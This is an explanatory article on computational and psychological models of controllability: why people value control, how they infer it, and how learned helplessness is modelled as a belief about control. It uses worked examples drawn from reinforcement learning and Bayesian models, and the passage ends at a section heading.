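# Computational models of the intrinsic value of controllability

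## Control, choice and reward: the basic ideas

Controllability is the extent to which an agent's choice of action changes the probabilities of what happens next. An agent here is anything that selects actions, such as a person, a rat or a computer program. For example, a person has a good deal of control over a light if the switch works, but none if it is disconnected. An agent's sense of control is its own estimate or feeling of how much control it has, and it may be wrong. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have built formal models of how agents form these estimates. They have also tried to model why people often prefer situations they can control even when control brings no extra reward, as if it had intrinsic value, meaning value that does not depend on the rewards it brings.

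Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, measured this preference in money. They had 50 people guess which of two shapes would pay £10. No rule connected the shapes to the money, so participants guessed right half the time and a guess was worth £5 on average. On each trial, participants could instead delegate the guess to an algorithm after seeing its success rate and fee. Delegating had the higher expected payoff on half of the trials, but participants delegated on only about 29% of all trials. They became indifferent between guessing and delegating only when the algorithm's expected payoff reached £8.15, so they would forgo £3.15 to make the guess themselves. Participants estimated their own accuracy at 57% on average, and correcting for this overconfidence reduced the amount to £2.50.

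The participants also seem to have known that they were losing money. Their estimates of how well they had delegated were about right on average, though individual estimates tracked individual performance only loosely. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, found a similar tendency with quiz questions. People bet on themselves rather than a partner in 64.9% of decisions, although their stated beliefs justified doing so in only 56.4%.

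### A need for control

The idea that people want control for its own sake is older than these experiments. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull traced motivation to four bodily needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. *A History of Human Motivation Theories* (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019) describes animal behaviour that did not fit this theory. Rats crossed an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar part of a maze, and monkeys learned to solve problems when the only reward was a look at their surroundings. In 1959 Robert White proposed that such behaviour comes from "effectance motivation", a satisfaction in producing effects and developing one's capacities that is expressed in curiosity, exploration and play. This is broader than a preference for controllability because it includes the pleasure of getting better at something.

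Julian Rotter's "locus of control" (1966) concerns what people believe about their control over events, not how much they want it. People with an internal locus think that what happens to them depends on themselves, while those with an external locus put it down to luck, fate or powerful others. Rotter's questionnaire, summarised in UBC Sauder's *Internal-External Scale (I-E Scale)*, has 29 items, and respondents choose one of two statements for each. Rotter's definition also differs slightly from controllability. In the wording quoted in LearnLab's *Locus of Control*, a belief in internal control covers events that depend on a person's "own relatively permanent characteristics" as well as on behaviour. Someone who expects to pass every exam through inborn talent would therefore count as internal, even if nothing they chose to do would change the result.

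White regarded effectance motivation as an innate tendency. Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner (2010), in *Born to Choose*, likewise argued that the desire for control is innate rather than learned, and they gathered evidence from research on animals, infants and the brain. When only one of two options will let them choose again, pigeons, monkeys and people all prefer that one, although choosing again costs extra effort and earns them nothing more. Four-month-old infants become upset when an experimenter breaks the link between their actions and a reward, even if the rewards keep coming. This is good evidence that the preference appears early but weaker evidence that it is inborn, since four months is long enough for an infant to learn that acting tends to bring good things. Leotti and colleagues accept that experience and culture alter how much people want to exercise control. They report a healthcare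 survey in which 95.6% of 823 respondents called having choices extremely important, while only 30.3% said the same of making them.

### Options, differences and rewards

That survey points out that much of the older work confuses three things: having options, having options that lead to different results, and getting what one wants. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (2019) calls these choice opportunity, instrumental contingency and reward rate, and treats all three as sources of the feeling of control. A person can have any one of them without the others. For example, a vending machine with two buttons that both deliver cola offers a choice that makes no difference, but a customer who wants cola gets it every time.

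Giovanni and Liljeholm (2026), in *Substance use and the value of control*, used a gambling task to separate free choice from differences between the options. Participants picked a "room" that held two gambling options, each with a pie chart showing its chances of producing each of several colours. They learned how much money each colour was worth only after committing to a room. In some rooms, they could choose freely between options with identical chances. In others, the chances differed, but a computer alternated between the options for them. Neither arrangement lets a participant steer towards the colour that turns out to pay. Participants can do so only when they choose freely between options with different chances, and only this combination counts as control. To rule out money as an explanation for room choices, the experimenters assigned the payoffs so that rooms with free choice or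 more divergent options never had the higher expected payoff.

### Four rooms

We can calculate with these ideas using a simpler set of imaginary rooms. Each room has two buttons, and every press yields either food or water.

| Room | Left button | Right button |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted | food | water |
| Shuffled | food 50%, water 50% | food 50%, water 50% |
| Same | food | food |
| Noisy | food 80%, water 20% | food 20%, water 80% |

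Most of the terms for describing such rooms come from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. A state is the situation the agent is in, such as being in the Noisy room. An action is something the agent can do there, such as pressing the left button. Each action has outcome probabilities, the chances of each possible outcome following it. In the Noisy room, the probability of food given a left press is 0.8, which modellers write as p(food | left) = 0.8. A reward is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent at the moment it arrives.

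An agent's policy is its rule for selecting actions. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto defines it as a function that gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. For example, "always press left" and "press left or right with equal probability" are both policies.

Value differs from reward in looking ahead. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, defines the value of a state as the reward that an agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. Most models count later rewards for less, by multiplying each one by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

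value = expected (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. Suppose a corridor gives no reward itself but leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 on the following step. With γ at 0.9, the corridor has an immediate reward of 0 and a value of 0.9, so an agent that chose only by immediate reward would ignore it.

Value also depends on the policy. Suppose an agent is hungry, so that food is worth 1 and water 0. In the Sorted room, always pressing left earns 1 per press, while pressing at random earns 0.5.

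If food and water are equally valuable, say worth 1 each, then a button's expected reward is the sum of each outcome's probability times its worth. The left button of the Noisy room gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, and every other button in the table also gives 1. All four rooms therefore have the same expected reward under every policy and at every discount factor. An agent that cares only about reward has no reason to prefer any of them, so if a person does prefer one, something other than this reward has to explain it.

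The condition of equal worth matters because without it the rooms can differ in reward. To a thirsty agent that has no use for food, the best button is worth 1 in the Sorted room, 0.8 in the Noisy room, 0.5 in the Shuffled room and 0 in the Same room. An agent that expected to be thirsty would therefore have an ordinary reason to choose the Sorted room. Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, make this point with the example of someone who has just eaten a large meal without a drink, and who wants water now but may want food a few hours later. Such changes of taste make it harder to claim that a preference for control is intrinsic, because an agent that chooses with future tastes in mind is still choosing for reward.

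### Entropy and mutual information

Several models of control measure it in bits, the unit of information theory. They start from entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. To calculate it, one takes the probability p of each possible outcome, multiplies it by the base-2 logarithm of p, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. A left press in the Noisy room falls in between:

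H = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8) − (0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits

The right button has the same entropy, since it only swaps the two outcomes around.

Entropy measures the uncertainty about one variable, and mutual information measures how much knowing a second variable reduces that uncertainty. Suppose an agent in the Noisy room presses each button half the time. Food and water then come out equally often, so an observer who can't see which button the agent pressed has 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome. Seeing the button press reduces this to 0.72 bits, so the mutual information between button and outcome is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

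In the Shuffled room, an observer is just as uncertain at the start, but seeing the button does not reduce that uncertainty. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, which means the room offers no control.

Mutual information depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on the room. If the agent in the Noisy room always presses left, the observer already knows which button was pressed and learns nothing more about it from the outcome. Mutual information then drops to 0, although the room itself has not changed. A measure of the control that a room offers therefore has to fix the agent's behaviour in some way. Empowerment, one of the main measures, uses the highest mutual information that any pattern of presses could produce.

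Measuring in bits also helps to reveal rival explanations for a preference between rooms, which exist because no two of the four rooms differ only in control. Each press has a certain result in the Sorted room but two equally likely results in the Shuffled room, so a person who prefers the Sorted room may simply dislike uncertainty. The Same room is as certain as the Sorted room but never yields water, so a person who avoids it may want variety.

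Mistry and Liljeholm held uncertainty constant by giving every slot machine in their experiment a 70% chance of one coloured token and a 30% chance of another, which fixes the entropy at 0.88 bits. To separate variety from control, they added rooms in which a computer alternated between the machines. If a computer did this in the Sorted room, the person inside would still receive food and water in turn, and could predict each delivery, but would control nothing. A preference for the room should then disappear if it came from a taste for control, but not if it came from a taste for variety. Curiosity is harder to exclude. People may like choosing because they are seeking information, as *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* points out, and a room whose buttons do different things offers more to learn.

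### Estimating control and valuing it

Models of control describe both how an agent estimates its control and whether it values that control. White's effectance motivation concerns value and Rotter's locus of control concerns estimation, and the two can vary independently. If someone presses left, right, left in the Shuffled room, there is a one in eight chance that the room delivers food, water, food, exactly as the Sorted room would. A person who concluded from this that their presses determined the outcome might give something up to stay, because they want control and wrongly believe they have it. Another person might understand perfectly well that they have control in the Sorted room and not value it.

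Someone who is indifferent between the Sorted and the Shuffled room may not have noticed the difference, or may see it and attach no worth to it. Behaviour alone often can't distinguish these cases, so an experimenter studying valuation must first establish what participants believe. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues asked participants how accurate they thought their own guesses were and corrected for the answers. Mistry and Liljeholm made participants practise on each slot machine until they could state its probabilities to within 0.2. Giovanni and Liljeholm displayed the probabilities as pie charts. Outside the laboratory, people rarely get this help and have to work out how much control they have from what happens after they act.

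## Controllability as something people infer

A person in an unfamiliar room sees only what they press and what arrives. They have to infer from this whether their presses affect what arrives, and predictability can mislead them. If a room alternates between food and water regardless of what anyone presses, its deliveries are predictable but the person has no control. In the Noisy room, even someone who knows the odds will mispredict one delivery in five, yet they have considerable control.

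A correlation between actions and outcomes can mislead as well. Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022), in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, give the example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster's statements tell us a lot about whether it will rain, but only because earlier weather lies behind both the statements and the rain. They therefore measure control by how much an action adds to a prediction that already takes the present state into account. The formal quantity is transfer entropy:

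transfer entropy = H(next state | state) − H(next state | state, action)

The first term is the uncertainty left after knowing the present state, and the second is the uncertainty left after also knowing the action. In the alternating room, both terms are 0 because the last delivery determines the next one. In the Noisy room, for a visitor who chooses between the two buttons at random with equal probability, transfer entropy equals the mutual information of 0.28 bits because only the button affects that room's deliveries.

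### The actor and the spectator

Someone new to an environment doesn't know the probabilities needed to calculate these entropies. Ligneul and colleagues propose that people instead compare the predictions of two models. An "actor" model predicts the next state from the current state and the action, while a "spectator" model uses only the current state. A driver needs an actor model because their own hand movements help predict where the car will go. A spectator model suits a passenger better, since the useful information comes from watching the driver's hands.

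Both models learn by the same rule. After each event, the model raises the probability p that it had given to that event:

p ← p + α(1 − p)

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and 1 − p is the prediction error, which is large when the event was unexpected. The model multiplies the probabilities of everything that did not happen by 1 − α, so that the total stays at 1. If actions matter, the actor model should make smaller errors than the spectator model. The estimate of control, Ω (omega), is a running average of the gap between them:

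Ω ← Ω + α_Ω × (spectator's error − actor's error − Ω)

The learning rate α_Ω sets how fast this average changes. Since each error is 1 minus a probability, the gap between the errors equals the actor's probability for what happened minus the spectator's.

We can illustrate this with three presses in the Sorted room, where left always brings food and right always brings water. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat the room as the only state, so the spectator model tracks only how often food comes. All probabilities start at 0.5, Ω starts at 0, and every learning rate is 0.5.

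| Trial | Press and outcome | Actor's probability for the outcome | Spectator's probability for the outcome | Gap | New Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, food | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right, water | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | left, food | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

On the first trial both models make the same error, so Ω stays at 0. Both then raise the probability of food to 0.75, but the actor model does so only for left presses. On the second trial a right press brings water. The spectator model assigns water a probability of 0.25, while the actor model, not yet updated for right presses, still assigns it 0.5. The gap is 0.25, and Ω moves halfway towards it, from 0 to 0.125. The spectator model then raises the probability of water to 0.625, which lowers that of food to 0.375. On the third trial a left press brings food, which the actor model assigns a probability of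 0.75. The gap is now 0.375, and Ω moves halfway towards it, to 0.25. If the third press had brought water instead, the gap would have been 0.25 − 0.625 = −0.375, and Ω would have fallen to −0.125.

Like mutual information, Ω reveals control only if the agent varies its actions. If the agent always pressed left, both models would learn from the same events and the gap between them would stay at 0.

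Ω then determines how much each model contributes to the next prediction. An S-shaped function turns it into a weight, lower-case ω, between 0 and 1:

ω = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Ω − threshold)))

The prediction is ω times the actor model's probability plus (1 − ω) times the spectator model's. The threshold is the amount of evidence a person needs before leaning towards the actor model, and β sets how sharply they switch. Suppose two people have seen the same three events in the Sorted room and both reached an Ω of 0.25, and β is 10 for each. The first person has a threshold of 0.1, which makes ω 0.82, and predicts that a right press will bring water with probability 0.67. The second has a threshold of 0.4, which makes ω 0.18, and predicts that the same press will bring food with probability 0.61.

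A spectator model is useful when the environment keeps changing, because the actor model is slow to learn an uncontrollable room. The actor model could eventually learn that every action leads to the same probabilities, but it has to learn this for each action separately.

### Testing the model

Ligneul and colleagues tested the idea with a task that used three shapes and three colours. On each exploratory trial, participants saw the current shape in two colours and picked one, and then a new shape appeared. No shape brought any reward. The task switched between four hidden rules. In two of them the next shape depended on the chosen colour, and in the other two it depended only on the current shape. All the rules had random exceptions, at a rate of 5% to 20%, so control varied independently of uncertainty.

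After every six or seven moves, the experimenters asked participants for two predictions, such as what would follow the circle if they picked blue and what would follow it if they picked yellow. The two answers should differ if the participant thinks the colour matters and match otherwise, so the comparison measures the sense of control without asking about it directly.

Fifty people did the task in a first experiment, 32 in a brain scanner, and 54 in a third experiment on stress. Across the three, the model that compares actor and spectator explained people's predictions better than an actor model alone. It also did better than two models that use only the actor's probabilities, one measuring control by how certain they are and the other by how much they differ between actions. The advantage was modest. In the first experiment, the actor-spectator model was right 72.1% of the time about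 whether a pair of answers would differ, compared with 66.5% for the actor model.

Participants also relied on a clue specific to the task. Only one of the four rules, a controllable one, allowed the same shape to appear twice in a row. In the first experiment, people gave different answers more often under that rule (82.3%) than under the other controllable one (75.6%). Ligneul and colleagues built this clue into their models, but people who used it were partly recognising a rule rather than measuring their influence. In the scanner, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the striatum varied with the difference between the two models' errors.

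The stress experiment came closer to showing that the two models can diverge. Before the task, 27 participants received mild electric shocks that they could learn to avoid by finding the right key out of six. Each of the other 27 received the same sequence of shocks as a partner in the first group, but their key presses had no effect. The task that followed had no shocks, yet the second group's fitted thresholds were clearly higher. Like the second person in the Sorted room, they needed more evidence before they treated a rule as controllable. The effect was greater in participants who had been more anxious beforehand.

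The participants' answers give weaker support. The group with unavoidable shocks gave identical answers more often, but the difference is significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.045), and overall accuracy was about the same in both groups. Every participant also went through one procedure or the other, so we can't tell whether helplessness lowered the sense of control or successful avoidance raised it.

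### Reflexes and learned responses

People can also use an estimate of control to decide how to act. *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Dorfman and Gershman, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which a cup of food moved away whenever newborn chicks approached it. The chicks could get the food only by walking away from it, and they struggled to learn this. Psychologists call their tendency to approach the food Pavlovian because it depends on the outcome associated with a stimulus, regardless of what the action achieves. An instrumental response depends on what each action has led to.

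Dorfman and Gershman suggest that the brain weighs the two according to how well each predicts reward. The Pavlovian predictor learns one expected reward for each stimulus, whereas the instrumental predictor learns one for each combination of stimulus and action. The value of an action is then:

value = w × Pavlovian value + (1 − w) × instrumental value

The probability that rewards are uncontrollable is w, and Bayes' rule updates it after every outcome. Suppose w is 0.5 and someone presses a key. The Pavlovian predictor gives a reward probability of 0.5, and the instrumental predictor gives 0.75. If the reward comes, the odds that rewards are uncontrollable are multiplied by 0.5/0.75, and w falls to 0.4. If no reward comes, the odds are multiplied by 0.5/0.25, and w rises to 0.67.

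When actions make no difference, the instrumental predictor's extra detail doesn't improve its predictions. It splits the same evidence among more cases, which makes its estimates noisier, so w should rise. People should then fall back on the reflex of acting whenever a reward is possible.

To test this, Dorfman and Gershman had people learn whether to press a space bar or hold still when they saw each of three coloured squares. Pressing was rewarded 75% of the time for one square, as was holding still for another. The level of control depended on the third square. In the low-control condition, either response to it was rewarded half the time, and in the high-control condition, pressing was rewarded 80% of the time. They measured reflexive behaviour by how much better people did on the square that called for pressing than on the one that called for holding still.

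This bias was larger under low control in both experiments (185 and 129 participants). A model with an adaptive w also explained the choices better than one with a fixed w. However, the differences in bias were small (0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations) and only just significant, and Dorfman and Gershman measured them after excluding about three in ten participants for poor performance.

The third square is a problem too, because it gives a reward at random half the time, which makes it both unpredictable and uncontrollable. Ligneul and colleagues found this confound in several earlier experiments and designed their own task to avoid it. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (2025) also objects that the estimate of control in Dorfman and Gershman's model fluctuates even while actual control stays constant. It proposes a steadier measure, but that measure tracks uncertainty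 about outcomes and does not distinguish between kinds of uncertainty.

### Influence over other people

Much of the control people care about is over how others treat them. Na, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Humans use forward thinking to exploit social controllability*, studied this with a bargaining game. In each of 40 rounds, a new partner proposed how to split $20. The participant could accept the offer, or reject it and leave both with nothing. With one team of partners, the next offer rose by $0, $1 or $2 after a rejection and fell by $0, $1 or $2 after an acceptance. The other team's offers were random. The partners were in fact a computer program, and nobody told the 48 participants that the teams differed.

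People learned to bargain with the team they could influence. They rejected 66% of its middling offers ($4 to $6), compared with 45% of the other team's, and received $5.90 on average instead of $4.80. Na and colleagues explained these choices with a model in which people look two rounds ahead. Its main quantity is "expected influence", the amount by which a person expects a rejection to raise the next offer. This averaged $1.33 for the controllable team and $0.98 for the other, while the true values were about $1 and zero. In an online version with 1,342 participants, the averages were $1.34 and $0.90.

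People who are unsure whether rejections work have good reason to give the possibility some weight, so the second figure isn't necessarily an illusion. The ratings participants gave afterwards are harder to justify. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their control over the random team at 43.7, although the online group gave a more realistic 25.6.

People also appear able to exploit control without reporting it. Another 27 people played the same game knowing that their partner was a computer. They too behaved as if they had more influence in the controllable condition, but their ratings of control hardly differed between conditions (62.7 and 56.9). The model doesn't explain how people arrive at their expected influence, since it treats this as fixed and leaves out the first five rounds, when most of the learning presumably takes place.

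### Control that depends on effort and money

In these tasks, a situation offers a certain amount of control, and people have to discover how much. In *The resource elasticity of control*, Solomyak, Emanuel and Eldar (2026) point out that control often depends on the resources a person puts in. A cyclist can shorten a commute by pedalling harder, but a bus passenger who has paid the fare can't get there sooner by paying more. Solomyak and colleagues call control "elastic" when extra resources increase it. They define control as influence over rewards, as Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan did in a 2009 model, whereas Ligneul's definition covers influence over events in general.

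Solomyak and colleagues had two groups, first 264 people and then another 250, play an online treasure hunt on different planets. On each trip, participants could buy one, two or three tickets (for 40, 60 or 80 coins) to board a vehicle to a treasure worth 150 coins, or walk for free and usually miss it. On some planets one ticket was enough, on others they needed all three, and on others no number of tickets helped much. Participants bought tickets more often on the controllable planets, and bought extra tickets mainly where they made a difference.

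A simple learner could manage this by treating one, two and three tickets as unrelated actions. To distinguish such a learner from one that understands elasticity, the experimenters gave participants three free tickets on each of their first five trips to a planet. If three tickets fail, the simple learner becomes less inclined to buy three and tries one or two. Someone who understands that fewer tickets can't work better will mostly give up and walk, which is what participants tended to do. On planets with little control, they bought tickets on 47% of trips. The model with elasticity predicted 49%, and the model without it predicted 63%.

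Participants who continued after failing went back to three tickets, which neither model had predicted. This is a sensible way to find out whether control is possible before trying to get it with fewer tickets. Solomyak and colleagues adjusted their model to allow for this behaviour, and it then fitted both groups better.

People also brought different assumptions to the game. Those who expected control to be elastic wasted money on extra tickets when one was enough, while those who expected planets to be controllable wasted money on tickets when none would work. The two tendencies were almost unrelated. People who overestimated elasticity also tended to report a pattern of symptoms in questionnaires that included a weak sense of agency and obsessive-compulsive traits. The correlation between the combined scores was moderate (0.33), and it doesn't show whether the assumption weakens the sense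 of agency or people who already feel powerless try harder to compensate.

### Making mistakes on purpose

A learner can get better evidence by choosing actions for what they will reveal. Spiering, Trier and colleagues (2025), in *Active disambiguation guides inferring controllability and cause in social interactions*, looked for this in people who shared a score with another player. In one of their games, participants pressed a button when they thought a hidden ball had passed a target. The score combined both players' performances:

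score = own performance × control + other's performance × (1 − control)

The participant's control might be 20%, in which case the other player determined 80% of the score. In one phase of the game, participants knew how well they played but had to work out their control and the other player's ability. A single score can't settle both. But someone who plays so badly that their own performance counts as zero removes the first half of the sum, and the drop in the score then reveals their control:

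control = (normal score − score after a deliberate mistake) / own performance

Suppose someone with a performance of 80 normally scores 56, but scores 40 when they fail on purpose. Their control is the 16-point drop divided by 80, or 20%. They can work this out without knowing how good the other player is.

Participants in the scanner group (31 people) made such mistakes on about 29% of the trials in this phase, compared with under 4% when they played alone and the score depended only on their own performance. The number of deliberate mistakes they reported afterwards closely matched the record. Their ratings became more accurate after a deliberate mistake. As the formula predicts, their estimates of control were higher when the score dropped more, and this increase was steeper if they thought they played badly.

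The experimenters paid a bonus for accurate ratings, which made it worthwhile to fail a round on purpose. People may be less willing to do this when they lose something by failing. Not everyone found the strategy, since only 36 of 69 online participants made enough deliberate mistakes to analyse.

### How the method changes with age

Spiering's participants were adults, and testing one's own influence takes some planning. In *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability*, Raab, Foord and colleagues (2022) give the example of a girl who always behaves well at a friend's house and always gets dessert. She can't tell whether her manners earn the dessert unless she sometimes misbehaves.

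They gave 90 people aged 8 to 25 a simpler version of Ligneul's task, with planes flying between three islands. One pilot flew to the island determined by the chosen plane's colour, and the other followed a fixed route whichever plane was chosen. Participants learned both sets of rules beforehand, but during the game they had to work out which pilot was flying. On each trial they chose between two planes, only one of which would go to different islands under the two pilots, so only choosing that plane could help them identify the pilot.

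Even the youngest children performed well above chance, and accuracy increased with age. Adults learned to pick the revealing plane more often as the game went on, while children's choices changed less and were more random. Simulations suggest that this randomness suits the way some children learn, because a learner who builds up the probabilities from experience does better by trying everything. Picking the revealing plane every time helps only a learner who already has the rules in mind. Working memory accounted for some, but not most, of the improvement with age.

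These results also limit what Ligneul's model can explain. Raab and colleagues included a version that learns actor and spectator predictions from experience, as in the three trials worked through above, but it was the best fit for only two of the 90 participants. A version that compares the same two kinds of prediction but derives them from the known rules fit most participants best, which is unsurprising because they had practised the rules. This suggests that people compare predictions with and without their own actions, and that how they form those predictions depends on what they already know.

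Participants of all ages were more accurate when they had control than when they didn't. Raab and colleagues interpreted this as a bias towards believing in control, since people seemed to need stronger evidence to conclude that their choices made no difference.

### Using control without wanting it

None of this shows that people value control for its own sake. Solomyak's participants paid for control, but it helped them reach treasure. Na's participants gave up money to influence later offers, which were then worth more. Ligneul's participants could gain only accurate predictions, but they never chose between a controllable period and an uncontrollable one, so they couldn't show a preference. An agent that cared only about rewards and accuracy could do well at all these tasks while being indifferent to control.

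The bias towards believing in control doesn't show whether people value control either. Na and colleagues speculate that people go on planning in uncontrollable situations because they prefer to have control. But people might equally expect control because their actions usually make a difference, without preferring it. The experiments with rooms of gambling options do measure preference, but they teach or show participants the probabilities, so participants don't have to infer how much control they have. An experiment could study both inference and preference by letting people discover which of Raab's pilots responds to their choices, and then asking which one they would rather fly with for the same pay.

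## Learned helplessness as a belief about control

Learned helplessness is a failure to escape something unpleasant after an earlier experience of being unable to escape. Its discoverers explained it as a belief about control that an animal forms in one situation and carries into the next.

### Escapable and inescapable shocks

*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) recounts how the effect was discovered by accident in a University of Pennsylvania laboratory. Two graduate students had given dogs 64 pairings of a tone with a shock they could not control. When the dogs were later put in a shuttlebox, where jumping over a low hurdle stopped the shock, most never learned to jump.

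In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier separated the effect of the shocks from the effect of having no control over them. One group of dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group was paired with one in the first, and its shocks started and stopped when its partner's did, regardless of what it did. A third group received no shocks. In the shuttlebox, the dogs that had controlled their shocks learned to escape as well as those that had received none, while their partners failed. The shocks alone could not explain this failure, because both groups had received the same ones. Dogs given escapable shocks before inescapable ones also learned normally, an effect Seligman and Maier called immunization.

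Researchers later found similar effects in rats and people. For example, Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that people who had been unable to stop a loud tone took longer to learn an escape response.

Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, attributed the failure to what the animals had learned. On their theory, an animal compares the chance of relief when it acts with the chance when it does not. If the two are equal for every action it tries, it concludes that its actions make no difference and expects the same in other situations. It then has less reason to try and is slower to notice when an action does work.

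### A prior belief about control

Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan turned this idea into a Bayesian model in 2009. The agent starts with a belief, called a prior, about how much control a new situation is likely to offer, and revises it as evidence comes in.

In *Psychiatry*, Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan give a simple definition of control based on the entropy of each action's outcomes. An agent can rely on an action that always has the same result, so low entropy suggests control. Low entropy isn't enough, though, because both buttons in the Same room reliably deliver food, and nothing depends on the choice between them. Even actions with reliably different results give little control if none of them produces what the agent cares about. A rat that could control a light but not the shock would still be helpless in the way that matters to it. A full definition therefore has to include whether the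 agent can achieve the outcomes it wants.

To keep the mathematics simple, Huys and colleagues then work with entropy alone. Suppose that slot machines pay between 1 and 5 points, and that an agent has pulled one of them n times. The probability it gives to a particular payout on the next pull is:

p(payout) = (α × 1/5 + number of times that payout has come) / (α + n)

The number α works like a count of imaginary earlier pulls whose results were evenly spread. If α is close to 0, the agent expects a new machine to keep paying whatever it pays first. A small α is therefore a belief in high control, because an agent that finds a good machine can keep going back to it. If α is very large, the agent expects every machine to pay at random, so the machines are as interchangeable as the buttons in the Shuffled room.

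Huys and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a blue machine that has paid 2 points twice and 4 points three times, and an orange machine that nobody has tried. We can compare a person whose α is 1 (high control) with one whose α is 20 (low control). Both expect 3 points from the orange machine. The blue machine has paid 16 points in all, so the first person expects (1 × 3 + 16)/6 = 3.17 points from it, and the second expects (20 × 3 + 16)/25 = 3.04. With one pull left, both should choose blue.

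With two pulls left, trying the orange machine might reveal whether it is worth pulling again. If it pays 5, the high-control believer expects (1 × 3 + 5)/2 = 4 points from a second pull, and if it pays 4, they expect 3.5. If it pays 3 or less, they can go back to blue for 3.17. Since all five payouts are equally likely, the second pull is worth 3.40 on average. The low-control believer learns much less, since even a payout of 5 raises their expectation only to (20 × 3 + 5)/21 = 3.10. Their second pull is worth 3.05 on average.

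| First pull | Expected total, high control | Expected total, low control |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | 3 + 3.40 = 6.40 | 3 + 3.05 = 6.05 |
| Blue | 3.17 + 3.17 = 6.34 | 3.04 + 3.05 = 6.09 |

The high-control believer should try the orange machine and the low-control believer should stay with the blue one, although both have seen the same five results. Because control is valuable in this model only for the points it brings, the model can explain why people who believe they have control explore more, but not why anyone would prefer control when it earns no extra points.

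### Carrying the belief to new situations

To explain helplessness, the model also needs the belief to spread from one situation to another. *Learned helplessness and generalization* (Lieder, Goodman and Huys, 2013) addresses this by treating a box with inescapable shocks as evidence about both that box and how controllable situations tend to be. Suppose an animal starts out treating every possible share of controllable situations as equally likely. It then gives the first situation a one in two chance of being controllable. If that situation turns out to be uncontrollable, Bayes' rule lowers the chance for the next one to one in three, and a second uncontrollable situation lowers it to one in four.

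In this calculation, a thousand shocks in one box still count as a single uncontrollable situation. *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* describes a model in which the length of the experience matters too. The model keeps one estimate of control for each context and another that covers all contexts. Its simulations compare an agent after 500 uncontrollable trials with one after 7,000, because animals become helpless only after extensive exposure.

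*Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning* (Lieder, Goodman and Huys, 2013) argues that a low estimate of control also makes mental effort look pointless. The most an agent can gain by thinking is the difference in value between its best action and the one it would have taken anyway, which is small when control is low. Suppose a thirsty agent doesn't know whether it is in the Sorted room or the Shuffled room. Working out which button to press would raise its chance of water from 0.5 to 1 in the Sorted room but would make no difference in the Shuffled room. If water is worth 1 and the effort of thinking subtracts 0.1, thinking is worthwhile only if the chance of being in the Sorted room is above 20%, so an agent that has come to expect little control will press at random.

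### Testing for the belief in people

Huys and colleagues tested their model on 17 healthy people and 15 people with major depression, who imagined visiting 100 rooms in a casino. In each room they made eight choices among slot machines, always with an untried machine available. The machines were erratic in the first 50 rooms and mostly reliable in the rest. The model gave people's actual choices an average probability of 0.54, compared with 0.48 for a simple learning rule that doesn't look ahead and 0.37 for chance. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about hopelessness behaved as if they had a lower prior belief in control, most clearly in the last 50 rooms.

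That looks like helplessness carried over from the first half, but everyone went through the rooms in the same order, so there is no way to know how they would have behaved without the erratic rooms. Reliable machines are also more predictable, and the task can't separate predictability from control.

Granwald, Dayan and colleagues (2025), in *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour*, tested whether a single prior influenced behaviour in two tasks. In one, 279 people decided whether to hand their tips to a robber or pay to fight. In the other, they decided whether to let a factory machine break down or pay to attempt a repair. Doing nothing always led to the bad outcome. The chance that acting would prevent it differed between robbers and between machines, and participants had to learn that chance by trying.

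In their model, a pessimistic prior can persist because it prevents the experience that would correct it. If a tip is worth 100 points and fighting to keep it costs 45, fighting is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 45% of the time. Suppose two people have priors that each carry as much weight as four earlier attempts. The first expects to succeed half the time and fights, because −45 + 0.5 × 100 = 5. The second expects to succeed 35% of the time and hands over the tip, because −45 + 0.35 × 100 = −10. A single success would raise the second person's estimate to (1.4 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 48%, enough to make fighting worthwhile, but they can't have that success because they never fight.

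A model with one prior for both tasks explained people's choices best in the first sample. Granwald, Triolo and colleagues (2025) added 248 people in *Exploring the Link Between a Prior Belief for Active Avoidance and Apathy*. Separate priors fitted this new group better across the whole session, but a shared prior fitted better in the first block of each task. In the combined sample of 521, people with more pessimistic priors reported slightly more difficulty in getting themselves to act (a correlation of 0.12), but the prior was unrelated to overall depressive symptoms (0.03). None of these people came from a clinic, so the link could be stronger in severe depression.

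### Whether passivity is learned

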